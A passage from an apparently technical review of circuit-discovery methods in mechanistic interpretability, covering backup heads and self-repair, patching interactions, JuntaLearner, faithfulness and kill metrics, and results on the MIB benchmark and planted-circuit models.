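Graph Circuit Learning doesn't yet beat the established methods. A method can also have a high AUC and still select edges poorly, because true circuits typically contain about 6% of the edges. It can rank most of the irrelevant edges low and still place many wrong ones at the top.

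The models are also tiny. The largest training graph has 262 edges and the largest test graph has 1,520, compared with about 32,000 in GPT-2 small. None of the models uses layer normalisation. Training on real language models would require known circuits for them, which nobody has. *MechRL* (2026) avoids this requirement by using reinforcement learning to train a single edge-removal policy on twelve behaviours, rewarding it when the remaining circuit is faithful. The policy then found faithful circuits for behaviours outside its training set without a new search.

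### Finding a circuit or building one

Conmy and colleagues tested their methods on a reset network because a search might build a behaviour instead of finding it. This risk is probably greater for a mask with thousands of adjustable values. Cao and colleagues cite a precedent in which Mallya and others taught an image classifier new tasks just by choosing which of its weights to switch off. Testing on new prompts does not rule this out, because a subnetwork built by the optimiser may work on new prompts too.

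Cao and colleagues had made a similar check. They repeated their searches on BERT after randomising its layers, and again after randomising its word embeddings as well. The table shows accuracy for part-of-speech tagging and the standard metrics for the other two tasks.

| Task | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
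| Recognising names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The scores drop a lot, especially on the two tasks that depend more on context, so the masks do find something the model learned in training. But random weights still score 71.5%. Some of that must come from the trained classification layer, which can learn the usual tag of each word. In trained BERT, the subnetworks for parts of speech lay in earlier layers than those for parsing and names, while in the reset model the subnetworks were spread evenly across the reset layers.

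Conmy and colleagues' version has no classification layer, but it also had some success on their reset network, mainly when ablated activations were set to zero. This is a good reason to avoid zero ablation when learning masks.

Tan and colleagues' results show that the problem can also arise in trained networks. Edge-level subnetwork probing reached 0.95 and ACDC 0.96 on the benchmark's behaviour score, where 1 means that circuits of every size fully preserve the behaviour. But only half of the edges in subnetwork probing's small circuits were correct, compared with 71% for ACDC. The comparison is indirect, because large circuits dominate the behaviour score, but it suggests that a mask can preserve behaviour well while including many wrong edges.

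The choice of replacement values can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the circuits found with patching were unsatisfying. Patching misses any component that behaves the same way on both prompts, as in the subject-verb agreement example.

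Bhaskar and colleagues tested their circuits more directly. They removed each edge of a circuit from the circuit and, separately, from the full model, then compared the damage. On all four GPT-2 tasks, the edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were almost proportional. Removing some other edges had no effect on the full model but a small effect on the circuit, perhaps because the circuit had lost the backups that normally compensate for them. The test cannot show whether the mask left out important edges. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend checking any insight from a circuit on the full model, whichever method found the circuit.

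## What does patching one component at a time miss?

A patch can have a small effect because another component compensates for it, as the backup name mover heads do in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing all three name movers at once and repeating path patching to see which heads then supplied the answer. Only four of the eight backups behave like ordinary name movers. Two copy both names equally, and the other two favor the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

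In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

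Philosophers call this kind of case preemption. In their usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it anyway. Suzy's throw made no difference if we judge it by what would have happened without it.

A made-up model shows why patching one component at a time is a problem for scoring components. Its output is p + b + n, where p is the primary head, b is its backup, and n is an irrelevant head. On the clean prompt, p is 1. The backup b equals 1 − p, and n is always 0.

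| Removed | p | b | n | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| n | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p and n | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p and b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup head and an irrelevant head can have the same activation and the same gradient in the intact model. In these cases, removing any single head has zero effect, even if it is the head that performs the task. A score that uses only removal effect, activation and gradient therefore cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

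### Self-repair in other models

Later components can compensate for an ablated head, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures it by comparing a head's direct effect on the correct answer's logit with the change in that logit after ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3.

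Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, can't be the general explanation for self-repair, though Wang and colleagues guessed that it produced the backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from attention layers that increased their contribution, and the rest came from late MLPs that normally push the top answer down and did so less after the ablation.

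McGrath and colleagues were trying to automate ablation with an algorithm similar to ACDC when they found the effect by looking at how the network changed under repeated ablations. They point out that the repair is usually incomplete, so an automated search still has some signal to use.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair of single heads across several model families, on ordinary text. For the same head, the amount of repair varied from almost complete on one token to none on another. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so that ablating a useful head improved the prediction. A fixed correction for self-repair would therefore not work.

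Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from other heads or MLPs. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, so if a head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream smaller and the division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of the repair. But it is not the main driver of the IOI backups, which kept about 80% of their increase in importance when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scale fixed.

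Later layers can also counteract earlier ones when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven open model families, though not in GPT-2, each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote.

### Effects that do not add up

Self-repair is one kind of interaction, in which the effect of one component depends on the state of others. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between noising and denoising measures it:

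interaction = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′, M(a′))

The invented head used earlier to define the two effects has an interaction of 4 − (−1) − 2 + (−4) = −1. Adding this to the denoising effect of 3 gives the noising effect of 2.

The effects of restoring and corrupting a head differ much more for name mover 9.9. Restoring it in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head does. The interaction is −2.281, so corrupting it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, and it ranks twelfth by that measure.

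Ranking by denoising also misses heads in the circuit. Denoising a duplicate token, induction or previous token head has almost no effect, because its output matters only if the later heads that use it are also working normally. All nine of these heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising.

Interactions between groups can be larger still. On 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than corrupting the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit push the model towards the correct name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name when it is corrupted.

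The joint effect of several components can also exceed the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as that sum.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that three of the four backups that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are corrupted. Among the other backups, the effect of 10.2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are corrupted, and 11.2 goes from hurting the task to helping it. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their contribution after the name movers were removed, a method that would also select heads that contribute steadily. So some of the "backups" are probably just weaker name movers.

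How much interaction a study finds depends on its prompts. The interaction is limited by how much the patch moves the component, how much changing the prompt moves the activations that bypass it, and how nonlinear the rest of the model is between those states. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in whether one word is singular or plural, noising and denoising rank GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For IOI with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation is 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

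Tracr models are a poor test of whether a method can handle interactions, because in 99 of 129 compiled programs the interaction was zero for every component and input tested.

### Looking for backups to a known circuit

If we already know the primary heads, we can remove them and see which others become important. Wang and colleagues did this by hand, and Gong and colleagues turned it into a score. For each remaining head, they measure how much ablating it changes the model's output when the primary heads are removed, then subtract how much ablating it changes the output when the primary heads are in place. In the invented model above, b scores above zero and n scores zero.

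With the three name movers as the primary set, this ranking separated the eight documented backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941. The best score computed from the intact model reached 0.665, and EAP-IG reached 0.581, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth gave an average AUC of 0.40, so the loss of the name movers in particular exposes the backups.

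The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The score agreed in direction with a direct measure of how much repair each head does in eleven of twelve cases, which also covered S-inhibition, induction and duplicate token heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Someone must also supply the primary set, so the method can complete a circuit but not find one from scratch.

### Pinning witnesses

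In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use an idea from the philosophy of causation to look for a way to score components without knowing which ones are primary. In the story of the two rocks, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw now counts as a cause.

The components held fixed are called witnesses. They lie downstream of the patched set M, and the researchers pin them to their values in the unpatched run, so that they cannot compensate. For noising, with a set of witnesses W, the effect is

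Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

The first term is the clean run. In the second term, M has its corrupted values while W keeps its clean ones. In the invented model, pinning b at 0 and removing p changes the output from 1 to 0, so p gets an effect of 1 instead of 0.

Since we rarely know which components to pin, the method averages over many random choices of patched sets and witnesses to produce a score called a witness-integrated set effect. This averaging can reveal a redundant pair because some choices patch both components, so neither can compensate for the other, while other choices patch one and pin the other.

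On IOI, this reverses the order of the two groups.

| Group of heads | Patched alone | With witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The 0.74 also indicates that the backups as a group contribute a fair amount even in the intact model, since corrupting them would have no effect if they were dormant. This fits the steady contributions of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10.

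### JuntaLearner

Estimating these averages by random sampling takes many runs for every component, which is too slow for large models. JuntaLearner, the search algorithm in *Slaying the Hydra*, instead learns which sets are worth testing. Each attention head has a trainable score that starts at zero, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Add random noise to the scores and select the k heads with the highest totals. The noise makes each step try a different set.
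2. Run the clean prompts with those k heads set to their corrupted values. Optionally, pin some of the heads downstream as witnesses.
3. Measure how far the logit difference falls, and adjust the scores so that sets causing a large fall become more likely. The selection is all-or-nothing, so this uses a straight-through gradient, as some mask methods do.

The set size k shrinks during training, from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 for GPT-2 small, and from 142 down to 7 for Llama-3.1-8B. Large sets can catch a primary head and its backup together, and small ones help separate the heads that matter from those that only seemed to matter because they were grouped with important heads.

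The researchers rank the heads by adding up the gradients recorded during training, after normalising each step and limiting how much any single step can count. They don't use the trained scores because the optimiser rescales each head's updates to a similar size, so a head with a large effect and one with a small but steady effect can end up with the same score. One run ranks all the heads, and a circuit of any chosen size consists of the top heads in that ranking.

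Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the algorithm on five tasks in each of three models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows averages over the 15 combinations for three measures, all of which give extra weight to small circuits. They are how much corrupting the circuit damages the task ("kill"), how faithful the circuit is, and how much more the corruption damages that task than other tasks ("net"). For exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG, the table uses rankings of heads by signed scores, which worked better than absolute scores.

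| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The results in the first row are optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings for each task using the same measures that the table reports. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely ahead of patching heads one at a time. Its clearer advantage over exact patching is speed on the largest model. On Llama's slowest task it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching, because the computation it needs does not grow with the number of heads. On the two smaller models it was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

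The witnesses contribute little to these results, and none of the three default settings pins any. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three measures on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3 it made the circuits more specific to their task but worsened the other two measures. Starting with large sets of heads and shrinking them improved all three measures on all three models, compared with training on single heads throughout. Witnesses correct the ranking of the IOI groups, but the improvement in finding circuits seems to come from patching heads in sets.

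### Mechanisms that single patches cannot tell apart

Backups can make the ranking from single patches misleading. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask the more basic question of which explanations of a model single patches could rule out, even with perfect measurements.

Suppose head A feeds head B, and their outputs can be described by two numbers, a and b. Unless it is patched, B copies A, so b = a, and both are 0 in the clean run. Suppose also that a formula predicts the logit difference from a and b. Adding the term a(b − a) to this formula would not change its prediction for any single-head patch. If only A is patched, B copies the new value and b − a is 0. If only B is patched, a is still 0. The term can be nonzero only when both heads are patched, so patching one head at a time can't show whether it belongs in the formula.

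| Experiment | a | b | a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A to 1, let B respond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch A to 1, hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Patch A to 1 and B to 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Patching A alone always gives b = a, and patching B alone leaves a at 0, so the extra term is zero whatever value we patch in. The two formulas therefore agree on every single-head experiment, but they differ by 1 when we patch A and stop B from responding. More generally, if the connection is b = ma + c and A's clean value is a₀, single-head patching can't detect the term (a − a₀)(b − ma − c).

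Such blind spots grow quickly. For two heads, a formula in which the powers in each term add up to at most three has 10 coefficients. Patching one head traces a straight line through the possible states, and along that line the formula becomes a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients. The two lines meet at the clean state, so together they determine 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 numbers and leave 3 of the 10 undetermined.

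| Heads | Coefficients | Fixed by single patches | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

These shares hold only for straight-line connections. Kadu and colleagues prove that single patches detect all polynomials below the fifth degree if the connection between two heads is a normalisation, and polynomials of any degree if it is a softmax, as in attention weights. Transformers contain both, so single patches are unlikely to miss an interaction completely in a real model. An interaction can still be almost undetectable if it is tiny wherever single patches reach.

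To see how often this happens, the researchers examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each run patched the outputs of two attention layers, separately and together, and summarised each output as one number. Single patches never completely missed any cubic formula. But in 171 runs, the term predicted from the connection was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when both layers were patched than when only one was. In 180 runs, this ratio was higher than for 95% of randomly chosen terms.

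The analysis uses only the internal states that each experiment reaches, not the model's answers. It shows that single patches would be poor at detecting this interaction, but not that the models contain it. The researchers also settled on the analysis after looking at the data.

### Testing one edge directly

Kadu and colleagues then measured an interaction on a known edge of the IOI circuit, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when the S-inhibition head's output is u and the name mover's is v, with 0 standing for each head's clean output. The test is

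T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T is the name mover's effect after the S-inhibition head has changed, minus its effect before. If T is zero, a researcher can measure the name mover's effect once and reuse the number. Ordinary single patches give the effect before the change, but measuring the effect after it requires setting both heads at once.

The researchers tested 12 pairs of heads on three prompts, and 31 of the 36 cases passed their checks. In the median case, the root-mean-square change in the name mover's effect over 256 combinations of u and v was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the effect's typical size. The largest change in each case had a median of 17.4%.

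A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small changes in all eight sentence templates. The comparison with unrelated heads failed because most of their interactions were too small to distinguish reliably from rounding error. We therefore don't know whether 2.62% is unusual for two heads in this model.

The researchers could not have predicted this result from single patches. When they fitted a cubic formula to the single-head data and used it to predict T, the median error was 7.45 logits, whereas guessing zero gave an error of 0.01.

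This near-zero interaction is consistent with the large ones among the name movers and their backups because the experiments differ. Backups interact with name movers because they change their output when the name movers are removed. Kadu and colleagues set the name mover's output themselves, which rules out any change of that kind and also blocks the route through the name mover's query, which is how the S-inhibition heads are thought to work. They tested whether the two fixed outputs combine by simple addition, and on this edge the outputs nearly do.

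When later heads can respond to upstream changes, S-inhibition heads do interact strongly with them. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 roughly halved the effects of both negative name movers. An effect measured for one head can therefore be reliable while that head's output stays fixed but badly wrong once an upstream change alters it.

Kadu and colleagues' test needs only two extra runs for each combination of values, so it is practical for a few edges that an explanation depends on. Applying it throughout a model would take much more compute, since GPT-2 small alone has 10,296 pairs of attention heads. Even testing every pair would miss redundancy that appears only when a whole group is removed, as with the three name movers.

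## How is a discovered circuit judged, and which methods do best?

For most behaviours nobody knows the true circuit, so researchers judge a discovered circuit by how it behaves. They run it alone, with everything outside it ablated, and compare its output with the full model's. The usual score is normalised faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is an average logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. If the full model's logit difference is 4, the empty circuit's is −4 and the discovered circuit's is 2, the faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. On average, a circuit that scores 0 does no better than the empty circuit, and one that scores 1 matches the full model. A circuit can score 1 and still fail on many prompts. For example, a circuit with a logit difference of 8 on half of the prompts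 and 0 on the rest scores 1, although it gives both names the same logit on the second half.

Older results don't always use this formula. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their IOI circuit is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. In the example, that calculation would give 2/4, or 50%.

A faithful circuit can still miss part of the mechanism, such as a backup. To test for completeness, researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. Arora and colleagues, studying circuits of neurons, apply the formula above to the rest of the model instead of the circuit, so the best score is 0. If ablating the circuit in the example lowers the logit difference only from 4 to 0, the score is (0 + 4) / 8 = 0.5, and half of the behaviour survives without the circuit. A third requirement, minimality, is that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. The full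 model is perfectly faithful and complete, so the first two tests are of little use without some limit on size.

### Scoring a method at every circuit size

Most search methods rank the edges and leave the user to decide how many to keep. To compare methods without making that choice, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark takes circuits of ten sizes from each method, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. *MIB* defines two scores from this curve:

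- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. The best score is 0.

Faithfulness has two scores, CPR and CMD, because researchers had been using it for two purposes. CPR suits a search for the components that help the model do the task, while CMD suits a search for all the components that affect its performance, including those that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

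Both areas use a linear scale for circuit size, so circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges get half of the weight, while those with less than 1% of the edges get less than 1% of it. A ranking that recovers nothing until the whole model is restored still gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the calculation draws a straight line between the last two points, which are 0 at half of the edges and 1 at all of them.

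### The benchmark's first results

The benchmark has four tasks. IOI and two-digit arithmetic were already well studied. The other two were new to this kind of research: multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The benchmark doesn't test a model on tasks that the model cannot do. For example, it leaves out the multiple-choice questions for GPT-2 small, which answers only 6% of them correctly.

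Every prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, because a different partner would change the task being tested. Researchers develop their methods on public data, but must upload their circuits to the leaderboard to have them scored on a private test set. The private IOI prompts contain names and objects that do not occur in the public training and test data.

The table shows some of the results. The first four columns are CMD, so lower is better. In the last column, which comes from a model with a known circuit, higher is better.

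| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | ARC (hard), Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
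| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG on inputs did best on average across CPR and CMD. Methods that select whole nodes did badly, partly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so their circuits use up the size limit quickly. The comparison does not include ACDC.

Exact edge patching is surprisingly inconsistent. It measures the effects that EAP and EAP-IG only estimate, and it has the best score in the table for IOI in GPT-2 small, but it scores far below both on the same task in Qwen-2.5. *MIB* suggests two reasons. The method is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge with all the others intact, which may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, since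 EAP also scores edges one at a time and reaches 0.15. Uniform gradient sampling considers many edges at once, but it is not the best method.

How a method ablates edges during its search also affects its score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP scores 0.03 with corrupted activations and 0.29 with mean activations. Corrupted activations do better partly because the benchmark also uses them for ablation.

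### Gains in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the eight circuit-finding methods that three teams submitted.

One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a run of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. On IOI, the average had a CPR of 2.43 in GPT-2 small and 1.88 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for EAP-IG on inputs. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, the gain was much smaller, from 1.16 to 1.19. The team submitted results for only these three combinations of task and model.

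Another team changed how edges are selected from EAP-IG's scores. An edge's score can be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, so the team recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped the edges whose sign was unstable. It also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for edges with large positive scores. Compared with EAP-IG on inputs, CPR rose on seven of nine combinations. CMD improved on three, stayed the same on three and got worse on three, the worst being multiple choice in Llama-3.1, where it rose from 0.14 to 0.45.

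The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its results were similar to those of exact edge patching, with a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

CPR can never exceed 1 plus the CMD of the same circuits. In these tables, EAP-IG on inputs has a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 1.85 on IOI in GPT-2 small, so the two scores must come from different sets of circuits, selected in different ways.

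In 2026, Arora and colleagues tested RelP on the benchmark's Llama-3.1 tasks. Its best variant had an average CMD of 0.08, compared with 0.08 for plain EAP and 0.10 for EAP-IG on inputs. So on the largest model, the simplest gradient method is about as good as its successors. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) score components without gradients, by how well each component's output lines up with the difference between the two answer tokens' representations. They report results comparable to those of gradient methods on smaller models.

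Matryoshka attribution has the highest CPR, averaging 5.6. In September 2026, it led the leaderboard on every combination of task and model, by 46% to 343%.

### Overshoot

The part of the curve below 1 can contribute at most 1 to CPR, so at least 4.6 of Matryoshka attribution's 5.6 comes from circuits whose outputs favor the right answer more strongly than the full model's do. Such circuits probably leave out components that suppress the right answer, and they describe the model's behavior poorly.

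An invented example shows how much the scores can disagree. Method A finds a small circuit that matches the model exactly. Method B's circuits produce none of the model's effect until they include 10% of the edges, and then they produce three times the model's effect. The first four columns give faithfulness at different shares of the edges.

| | Up to 0.5% | 1–5% | 10–50% | 100% | CPR | CMD | CRS |
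|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Method B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2.28 | 1.42 | 0.39 |

CPR strongly prefers B, and CMD strongly prefers A. The last column is the circuit recognition score (CRS), which Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed in *Slaying the Hydra*. It treats any faithfulness above 1 as 1, and then averages over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale:

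CRS = Σ wⱼ · min(1, fⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

Here fⱼ is the faithfulness at the j-th size, and wⱼ is the spacing between the logarithms of neighbouring sizes. The range from 0.1% to 1% of the edges therefore gets about as much weight as the range from 10% to 100%.

CMD penalises overshoot but still gives small circuits almost no weight. For subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare a ranking that recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards with one that recovers none of it until the circuit includes about 1% of the components, and then overshoots. The second ranking scores better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD (0.05 against 0.06, where lower is better), but the first scores better on CRS (0.76 against 0.59).

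Arora and colleagues, who developed Matryoshka attribution, also criticise CPR because its unbounded logit difference lets very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes hide failures at others, and because its linear scale favours large circuits.

Overshoot explains much of Matryoshka attribution's lead, but not all of it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared its published node circuits with those of their own method, JuntaLearner, on all twelve combinations of task and model in the benchmark. The average CMD is 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution and 0.24 for JuntaLearner, while random rankings of edges score about 0.7. Matryoshka attribution still has the higher CRS, because its faithfulness rises faster at small sizes. It finds small circuits that recover the behaviour, but its larger circuits far overshoot the model's behaviour.

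### Removing the circuit

Faithfulness is about what the circuit can do when it runs alone. The kill and net scores that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used to test JuntaLearner are about what the model can do without it. Kill is the share of the behaviour that disappears when we patch corrupted values into the circuit:

kill = (full model − model with circuit patched) / (full model − model with everything patched)

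With logit differences of 4, 0 and −4, this is 4/8 = 0.5. It equals one minus the completeness score above.

A circuit can have a high kill score because it contains components that the model needs for almost everything. Net therefore subtracts the average damage that the same circuit does to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

Suppose a circuit has a kill of 0.5 on its own task and kills of 0.1, 0.3, 0 and −0.2 on four other tasks. The −0.2 counts as 0, since improving one task should not make up for harming another. The average damage to the other tasks is 0.1, so the net score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

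The correction can completely change how a method scores. In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG with signed scores matched the strongest methods on kill in four of five tasks, but its net score was negative in three. It kept choosing the same heads whatever the task. MLPs show this lack of task specificity even more clearly. In GPT-2 small, patching the first MLP alone destroys performance on every task tested, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculate kill and net from attention heads only.

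JuntaLearner beats Matryoshka attribution on kill and net across the benchmark, as one would expect from how the two are trained. Matryoshka attribution keeps a set of components and patches the rest, which is how faithfulness is measured, while JuntaLearner patches the set itself, which is how kill is measured. The same researchers proposed JuntaLearner and both scores it wins on, so it would be good to see others use these scores too. I would still choose by purpose, using Matryoshka attribution to find components that can produce a behaviour and JuntaLearner to find components whose removal disables it.

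### Models with a planted circuit

All the scores so far measure behaviour, and a circuit with the right behaviour may still have the wrong edges. To check the edges, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. Tracr models have known circuits, but they don't resemble trained networks and mostly lack the interactions that make real circuits hard to find. The InterpBench models, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, are a compromise because they learn their known circuits through training.

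The last column of the benchmark's table uses a model of this kind, trained to do IOI. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) over edges, which Conmy and colleagues also used to test ACDC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit, so guessing gives about 0.5.

EAP-IG on activations scores highest, at 0.81. EAP-IG on inputs, the best method overall by behaviour, scores 0.71, slightly worse than plain EAP. Exact edge patching scores 0.28, so it usually ranks the true edges below the others. EAP does better with means (0.78) than with corrupted activations (0.73), the reverse of its CMD results. These results cover only one model and one circuit, so I wouldn't read much into small differences, but the methods that do well by behaviour are clearly not always the ones that identify the correct edges.

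Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, give more evidence of this from ten InterpBench models, each with a known circuit planted in it. They ran EAP-IG 30 times on each model, keeping as many edges as the planted circuit has, and measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. The planted circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 100% of answers. On average, EAP-IG's circuits agreed as often as the planted circuit in one model and more often in the other nine, so a score based on behaviour would rank them above the planted circuits in those nine.

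Even when a circuit is planted, deciding which edges belong to it takes some interpretation. InterpBench's own evaluation keeps or ablates whole nodes. Geng and colleagues found that an edge-level version that copied only the listed edges could leave out contributions that the node-level version preserves. They had to keep every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit to make the two versions give the same outputs.

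### Does the score choose the better circuit?

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness score also depends on seemingly minor choices in how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. In the same year, Shi and colleagues turned the usual requirements into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit and whether the circuit is minimal. Of the six published circuits they tested, those built into a model passed, while those discovered in trained models met the requirements only to varying degrees.

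A score can be imperfect and still be useful for choosing between two circuits. Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness is reliable even for that. They gave each circuit two scores:

- Faithfulness is the closeness of the circuit's output probabilities to the model's on 100 validation prompts, measured by KL divergence.
- Held-out behaviour is how often the circuit gives the same top answer as the model on 100 other prompts, including the model's mistakes. For greater-than, it is how often the circuit gives a valid year.

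Faithfulness misranks a pair of circuits if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score has worse held-out behaviour. Both circuits in a pair have the same size, since a larger circuit would have an advantage.

The first experiment used published circuits for IOI, greater-than, Python documentation and acronyms instead of a search algorithm. The researchers made variants of these circuits by swapping some components for others from outside the circuit. When corrupted activations came from other prompts, ranking by faithfulness put between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of variants in the wrong order, depending on the task. Replacing activations with zeros gave much worse results. On greater-than, 53.4% of pairs were misranked, and the circuit ranked higher was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

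The second experiment compared the circuits found by four search methods, each run 30 times on the same tasks. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked a pair of circuits when activations came from other prompts. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in held-out behaviour for the misranked pairs, in percentage points.

| Method | Two discovered circuits | A discovered and a published circuit |
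|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 5.6% (2.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 42.4% (1.5) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 11.1% (1.6) |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 13.2% (2.0) | 15.0% (0.3) |

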